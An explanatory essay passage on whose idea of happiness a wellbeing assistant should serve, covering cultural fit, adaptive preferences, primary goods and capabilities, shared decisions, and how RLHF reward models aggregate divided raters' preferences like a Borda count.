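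All of these studies are correlational. Happier people may make friends more easily and pick up local habits from them, or people who do badly in one place may move to another. Vogel, Gebauer and Hegner (2026) report what they describe as the first experimental test, three experiments with 1,251 people, in *On the inner workings of the person–culture match effect on well-being*. A match raised well-being only for people who considered their culture central to who they are, and it did so more consistently for mood than for life satisfaction or self-esteem.

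Vogel (2026), in *Cultural Alignment and Psychological Well-Being*, reviews 30 publications and finds benefits from matching one's culture on traits, values, politics and religion, though not for every trait or value. For example, non-religious people in secular countries often gain little or nothing. Most of the research comes from Western and industrialised countries. The review also suggests that a match is unlikely to help people who are unaware of it. *When Reality Meets Perception* complicates that idea with data on religiosity, in which life satisfaction was associated only with the actual match and positive feelings only with the perceived match.

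Living by one's own ideal of happiness can conflict with fitting into one's culture. If a user wants a calm life in a country where most people want excitement, the program may have to choose between helping her find calm and helping her fit in. *Happiness maximization is a WEIRD way of living* calls for studies of how people fare when their ideal of well-being differs from their culture's, so the evidence does not yet settle which choice is better. But the benefits of fitting in are mostly small and do not reach everyone, so they are a weak reason to talk her out of wanting calm. They are still a reason to tell her about a local meditation group, where she could find calm and fit in.

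### Ideals formed under pressure

The most serious objection to the own-ideal standard is that people may want too little because they have never been able to get more. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, calls such preferences adaptive. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes because they are out of reach, and he doesn't notice the change, unlike someone who deliberately learns to enjoy a cheaper hobby.

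The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so Sen thought it more likely that they had learned to expect little than that they were healthier. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a desert area of southern India who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme gave them information about their situation, they did not seem to consider it unhealthy or unjust.

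The own-ideal standard handles lowered expectations poorly. If a woman's level of calm is 2 and she wants it to be 4, a program can close the 2-point gap by making her calmer or by persuading her that 2 is all anyone can expect, and the change in the gap does not show which happened. Equivalent income has a similar weakness, because a person who has stopped minding her back pain would pay little to be free of it.

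Deprivation does not always make people want less of what they lack. The World Happiness Report found that people in poorer countries were less likely to have felt calm the day before but somewhat more likely to prefer a calm life. They may still have given up on excitement, because taking risks is more dangerous for people without savings. Asking people only which life they prefer cannot show whether they want calm because they lack it or because they have given up on excitement.

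One reply is to count only the ideals that people would still hold after reflection and with good information. In *Cultural Differences and Philosophical Accounts of Well-Being* (2004), the philosopher Valerie Tiberius argued that evidence of cultural variation does not rule out a universal account of well-being, because such an account can specify the form of well-being and leave the content to differ. For example, it could hold that a person's life goes well when it meets the standards they would accept on reflection, even if those standards favour serenity in one place and enthusiasm in another.

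Suppose two users say their ideal evening is a quiet one at home. One has spent years going to parties and prefers to read. The other has never been out in the evening because her husband forbids it. They give identical answers to the questionnaire, but the designer could tell them apart by asking whether they have tried the alternatives, whether they would want the same thing if nobody objected, and whether they are content with how they came to want it. The second user's answer to the first question would be no, but if she answered yes to the other two, the designer would have less reason to doubt her ideal, although her husband's ban would still be wrong.

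This test cannot be completely neutral between cultures. Asking people to question their ideals on their own suits those who value independence better than those who think a wise person listens to parents or teachers. The designer could let people reflect in whatever company they trust, but that company may include the husband. It is also hard to know what someone would want if they were better informed. A program can sometimes find out by offering a trial, such as a free ticket, and asking again afterwards.

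The average would not become a better target if a user's preferences failed the test. If she wants too little because her options are poor, the average of other people's ideals is still not her own. The obvious remedy is to improve her options and then see what she wants.

### Means instead of ends

A welfare target can be to improve people's options. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a fair society should distribute primary goods, which include rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. He presumed that rational people would want these things whatever else they wanted. A designer using this approach doesn't have to decide whether calm is better than excitement, or whether happiness is a feeling.

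The regional regression gives this approach some support. Satisfaction with one's freedom was associated with a ladder rating 0.26 to 0.28 points higher in all three regions, the most consistent figure in the table. Higher income and having no health problem were also associated with higher ratings in every region.

Sen objected that people need different amounts of resources to do the same things. A person who uses a wheelchair may need much more money than someone else to get around the same town. He proposed looking at people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Capabilities therefore allow for different ideals, since someone who can afford concerts but never goes to one is no worse off by this measure.

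Someone still has to decide which means matter. In 1973 the philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that Rawls's primary goods serve people with individual plans better than people whose ideal of a good life requires a certain kind of community. Money, for example, is more useful to someone who wants a skydiving lesson than to someone who wants to live in a village where everyone stops work for evening prayers. Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities includes the ability to plan one's own life, which a person who thinks children should follow their parents' plans may see as a rival ideal.

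Ranking the means raises the same difficulty. Suppose a city can afford one of two programmes. The first adds 4 units of income and 1 unit of free time to each resident's life, and the second adds 1 unit of income and 3 units of free time. If *w* is the weight of income and 1 − *w* the weight of free time, the programmes are worth

first: 4*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 3*w*

second: 1*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*

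The first programme is better when *w* is above 0.4. If every resident's weight for income is between 0.5 and 0.9, they all agree on the first programme, and the city doesn't need to average their weights. If some residents have a weight of 0.3 and others 0.7, either programme will favour some ideals over others. A third programme that added 4 units of income and 3 of free time would be best for everyone, but cities can rarely afford such a programme.

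Part of the answer is to let people do the ranking themselves. The city could offer each resident a choice between higher pay and longer holidays, so nobody has to settle on a value for *w*. This works for means that people can have in different amounts, but not for clean air or a quiet street. Rawls accepted in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that no set of institutions can affect all ways of life equally, and asked only that a government not aim to favour one of them. Means can also change the ideals they are meant to serve. If people in richer countries more often want an exciting life because they can afford the risk, a program that makes its users richer may shift their ideals even if excitement is not one of its goals.

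### Decisions that bind everyone

Many of the assistant's decisions can differ by user, because one person's walk by the lake does not normally prevent another from dancing. The own-ideal standard needs no compromise between cultures for these decisions. Public holidays and office noise are different, because much of a holiday's value comes from everyone having the same day off, and people who share an office have to share its noise.

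A hypothetical town of 1,000 people is planning a new annual holiday. Six hundred prefer a street festival and 400 prefer a quiet day. Each person gets 10 points of enjoyment from their preferred holiday and 2 from the other. A subdued festival, halfway between the two, gives everyone 4. Letting each person choose their own day off gives everyone only 5, because their friends would be at work.

| Arrangement | Festival-lovers | Quiet-lovers | Average for the town |
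|---|---|---|---|
| Festival every year | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Quiet day every year | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |
| Subdued festival every year | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Festival six years in ten, quiet day in the others | 6.8 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Separate days off | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| One date, with the festival in one district | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

The subdued festival has the lowest average because hardly anyone enjoys it. If it gave everyone 7 points, it would beat an annual festival even on the average. So the midpoint isn't always a bad compromise, but the town would have to ask people how much they liked it, because it couldn't tell from their ideals alone.

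The last arrangement does best because it separates the choice of date, which must be the same for everyone, from the choice of what to do that day, which the other arrangements also make collectively. Once the festival has its own district, the noise only slightly bothers people who prefer quiet, and the town has to compromise only on the date and the location. If people disagree about the date, the town can use the median of their preferred dates or alternate between two.

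Decisions can't always be separated this way. A small office may have only one room, where music that helps one person concentrate distracts another. Headphones solve the problem of music but not of a colleague who likes to talk. The people in the room then have to agree on a rule, such as quiet mornings and sociable afternoons, and each will spend part of the day in conditions they wouldn't have chosen.

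Personal decisions can also become shared ones when enough people make them. If the assistant recommends the same quiet lake to 5,000 users on the same Sunday, the suggestion may suit each user individually, but the lake will be too crowded for anyone to have a quiet walk.

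## What AI models learn from pooled human judgements

So far the designer has written down a target and built the assistant program around it. Chatbot developers usually start instead by asking people which of two answers is better, many thousands of times, and then train the program to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Nobody has to define happiness, but the method still combines the choices of people with different ideals into one target.

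### Fitting a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot writes two answers to the same request, such as "What should I do on Saturday evening?", and a rater picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives every answer a score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, they usually assume that each answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers *a* is

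*e*^(*r*(*a*)) / (*e*^(*r*(*a*)) + *e*^(*r*(*b*)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is 50%. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. The developers adjust the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. They then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

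Treating inconsistent choices as random error makes sense for a single rater. But suppose 55 raters out of 100 choose a calm evening and 45 choose an exciting one. The best-fitting scores put calm ahead by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters thought calm slightly better but each chose the exciting evening by mistake 45% of the time, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the raters disagreed or were each unsure.

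In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but the reward model never receives it. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose raters mostly come from richer families. Most of these raters would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which greatly harms the few who need it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

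### A hidden vote

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that training a reward model on people's pooled choices between pairs of answers can act like a Borda count, a voting method that scores options by rank. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

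If an answer wins more comparisons than the reward model predicts, raising its score improves the fit. At the best fit, each answer's predicted share of wins therefore equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank the answers by their share of wins. This is also the Borda order, because a voter gives an option one point for each option they rank below it.

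Suppose raters compare a calm, a mild and an exciting answer. In a two-camp group, 55% rank them calm, mild, exciting, and 45% rank them in the reverse order. In a three-camp group, 40% put calm first, 40% put exciting first, and both of these camps put mild second. The other 20% put mild first and split evenly between calm and exciting for second.

| Points per hundred raters | Calm | Mild | Exciting |
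|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | 110 | 100 | 90 |
| Three camps | 90 | 120 | 90 |

In the two-camp group, calm wins, which is the majority's ideal. In the three-camp group, mild wins although only one rater in five thinks it best. Pooling can therefore produce either the majority's ideal or a compromise that few raters think best, depending on how the raters divide. The result also depends on whom the developers recruited, since a few more raters from one culture could reverse a 55–45 split.

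Training can also make a chatbot give a narrowly preferred answer almost every time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the ideal case, a chatbot's new chance of giving an answer is proportional to its old chance multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is how strongly the training favours higher scores. The best-fitting scores for the two-camp group are about 0.13 for calm, 0 for mild and −0.13 for exciting. If the chatbot originally gave each answer a third of the time, a *β* of 10 makes it give the calm one 75% of the time and the exciting one 5%. With a *β* of 50, it gives the calm one 99.9% of the time, and 45% of the raters almost never see their favourite.

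Raters who understand this have a reason to misreport. If the 45% who want excitement claim to prefer mild, then exciting, then calm, the mild answer beats the calm one by 145 points to 110, which is the result they prefer of the two. If those rankings were honest, the totals would be the same, and mild would win even though 55% of raters put calm first and the median of all raters' ideals would be calm. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also warns that a Borda count can reject an option that beats every other head to head.

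The vote also doesn't measure how much people care. If 55 raters prefer calm to exciting by 1 point of enjoyment and 45 prefer exciting by 5, the exciting answer would give the group more enjoyment in total. But the raters would make the same choices if every preference were worth 1 point. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices, however many there are. Ordinary training ranks answers by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every answer. That is unlikely here, since raters may disagree much more about a street party than about dinner with a friend.

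### When the vote is not a Borda count

Later work has made the result look less universal. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) stresses that the result assumes unrestricted reward functions. Real reward models score answers by features they share, so raising the score of one answer that describes a quiet evening also raises the scores of others that do. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this type can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in practice.

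The outcome also depends on how developers process the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. This produces a Copeland count, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. After the 45% switch their first choice to mild, calm still wins both of its contests 55 to 45, so a Copeland count chooses calm where a Borda count chooses mild. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports another exception, a result by Xiao and colleagues that training follows the majority if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

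Near-duplicates can also change a Borda winner. Suppose the chatbot writes nine versions of the mild answer, and raters choose between the versions at random. With the switched votes, the calm answer wins 55% of its comparisons. Each mild version wins 45% against calm, 50% against the eight other mild versions and 100% against exciting, an average of 54.5%. Calm now wins, although nobody's opinion has changed. In work described in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide what counts as a close resemblance.

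Nash learning from human feedback does not use scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat on average, which helps when majority preferences form a cycle. But if one answer beats all the others, the trained model gives that answer every time, so the 45% who want excitement do no better than they would with scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The lower figure showed that the combined data mixed two standards, even though the model was not told which standard each rater used. A designer could use the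 same method to find that "go to a concert" divides people while "have dinner with a friend" does not.

### Raters in five countries

While these results concern what training would do with a given set of opinions, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined which opinions the data can contain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60 and chose among four answers to each. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was an ordinary answer from Meta's language model, Llama.

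Most of the requests concerned two contrasts that researchers had found in worldwide surveys. One is between traditional and secular values, and the other is between emphasizing security and emphasizing self-expression. Participants' scores clustered around "balanced" in every country, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Scores were similar across countries, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country, as it is for ideal excitement.

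The cluster in the middle is weak evidence that people like balanced answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0 or 1 for the two ends and 0.5 for a balanced answer, then averaged each person's choices, so someone who alternated between the two ends also gets 0.5. Each person answered only about 14 requests across the two contrasts, so some of the spread between people is probably noise.

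Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models, and the models' answers varied far less than people's did. Almost all the English answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The answers leaned this way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

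Raters usually choose among answers that models have written, so they can only express preferences that those answers reflect. On average, a set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four answers with "diverse values" raised this to 60%. Similarly, if every suggestion for Saturday is mild, a rater who longs for silence can't show that preference.

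Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on training with two Llama models and four training methods, using GPT-4o as a rater that always favours one value. When the candidate answers were ordinary ones, even from 21 models, fine-tuning hardly moved the Llama models towards that value. With deliberately varied answers, the trained models beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, the experiment shows that varied answers make a preference easier to learn, but not that human users would be happier.

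The team then used varied answers to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see when a group is divided. An older dataset from the AI company Anthropic has only 115 raters, 28 of whom supplied most of the judgements. Even the newer data does not directly measure how people want to feel, because Zhang and colleagues chose the survey's questions to contrast social values.

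Raters may also disagree about what an assistant is for. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) reports preliminary findings that link what people want from AI to their culture's ideas about the self and its surroundings. A rater who rejects "Go dancing!" may dislike dancing or may dislike taking orders from a program. The comparison records a vote for the other answer in either case.

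### Models and ideal affect

In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, an American model, and ERNIE 4.5, a Chinese one, to imagine being a person and rate how often they would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings. They gave each model the questionnaire 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The table compares the models' average ratings with those of the people in the 2025 meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues.

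| Source of ratings | Ideal excitement | Ideal calm |
|---|---|---|
| Models, English prompts | 4.52 | 4.93 |
| Models, Chinese prompts | 4.12 | 4.72 |
| People, whole pooled sample | 3.54 | 3.95 |

The models rated calm above excitement, as people do, but rated both far higher than the human averages. The American model rated excitement lower than the Chinese one did (4.00 against 4.65), although European Americans rate it higher than East Asians do. With English prompts, ERNIE rated ideal calm at exactly 5 in all 100 runs, whereas a sample of people would give widely varying ratings.

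Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to training on human feedback, which they think has given the models a relentlessly positive "service persona". This is plausible, but they did not compare the models before and after that training. They also treat high ratings for both excitement and calm as unlike human answers, although people who want more of one tend to want more of the other. The near-maximum ratings and the lack of variation are stronger evidence that something other than human ideals produced the answers.

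The models' other outputs differ from their questionnaire ratings. When Hu and colleagues asked the models to describe their ideal state freely, GPT-4o used an average of 0.06 words for excited feelings, compared with 1.88 for ERNIE. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) tested how well models predict people's emotional reactions across languages. The models favoured high-arousal feelings, neglected low-arousal ones and had particular trouble in Japanese. A model can therefore rate calm at 5 on a questionnaire and still overlook it when interpreting a situation.

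*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found a similar gap between ratings and choices. Ten models rated how they would feel about gaining or losing money and made decisions about money. The reported feelings were systematic but did not fully match the decisions, and in most models gains carried more weight in the ratings than in the choices. The designer would therefore learn more by counting how many quiet and lively evenings the assistant suggests than by asking it to rate them. None of these experiments trained a model on raters with different ideal feelings and then measured what it recommended, so the two worked votes remain predictions.

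### When features come apart

Raters can also agree completely and still leave the target undefined. Suppose they compare only two of the four lives from the earlier example, the fortunate and content one and the unlucky and miserable one, and everyone prefers the first. The weighted index of fortune and contentment scores the first life 1 and the second 0, whatever the weight *w* on fortune. Even a *w* of 1.5, which gives contentment a negative weight, fits the raters' choices perfectly. Those choices therefore don't determine how to score someone who is fortunate but miserable. A trained model will still score that person, and the score will depend on accidents such as which feature was easier to detect.

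*Generalised models*, a short series of posts by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, studies what happens to a goal when the picture of the world behind it becomes more detailed. There are usually several natural ways to extend the old goal, and they all give the same answer in familiar cases. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for what happens when they give different answers in a new case. "Happy" works well as a single feature while good fortune and contentment go together, but it splinters when an AI assistant meets a user who has a good salary and is miserable.

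Estimating a spread of scores would not reliably warn the designer, because this method detects disagreement in the data and these raters never disagreed. The designer could instead fit several reward models to the same choices and check whether they score the new case differently. Adding mixed lives to the comparisons would also help, but the raters would then split into groups, and a single reward model would combine their judgements through an implicit vote.

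When conceptions of happiness diverge in a particular case, the assistant could average them, ask the person, or stay cautious. Suppose a user has a secure but tedious job, and the assistant scores three suggestions by their effects on the user's fortune and contentment.

| Suggestion | Fortune | Contentment | Average | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a choir | 0 | +2 | 1 | 0 |
| Quit and travel | −3 | +6 | 1.5 | −3 |
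| Work overtime | +4 | −3 | 0.5 | −3 |

Averaging the raters' judgements favours quitting. The result depends on a weighting of fortune against contentment that no rater supplied, and a different list of continuations would give a different average. Quitting is also the riskiest choice for a user who cares mainly about security.

Asking the user works better if they have a view. Someone who cares only about contentment should quit, and someone who cares only about fortune should take the overtime, so the program can learn a great deal from one question. Asking also fits the own-ideal standard. But Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have not yet spelled out from preferences that are not settled at all. A user who has never had to choose between security and contentment may form a view only while answering, and the wording of the question could influence it. For a decision as large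 as leaving a job, the program should probably ask more than once.

A cautious program picks the option whose lower score is highest, which here is the choir. A simpler rule is to suggest only things that make the user no worse off on either count. This rule needs no exchange rate, because it depends only on whether each effect is good or bad. It suits a program that has not yet received an answer, or one whose mistakes would be hard to undo. But it rules out every real trade-off, so a user who would be much happier travelling could join the choir and still spend years in the same tedious job.
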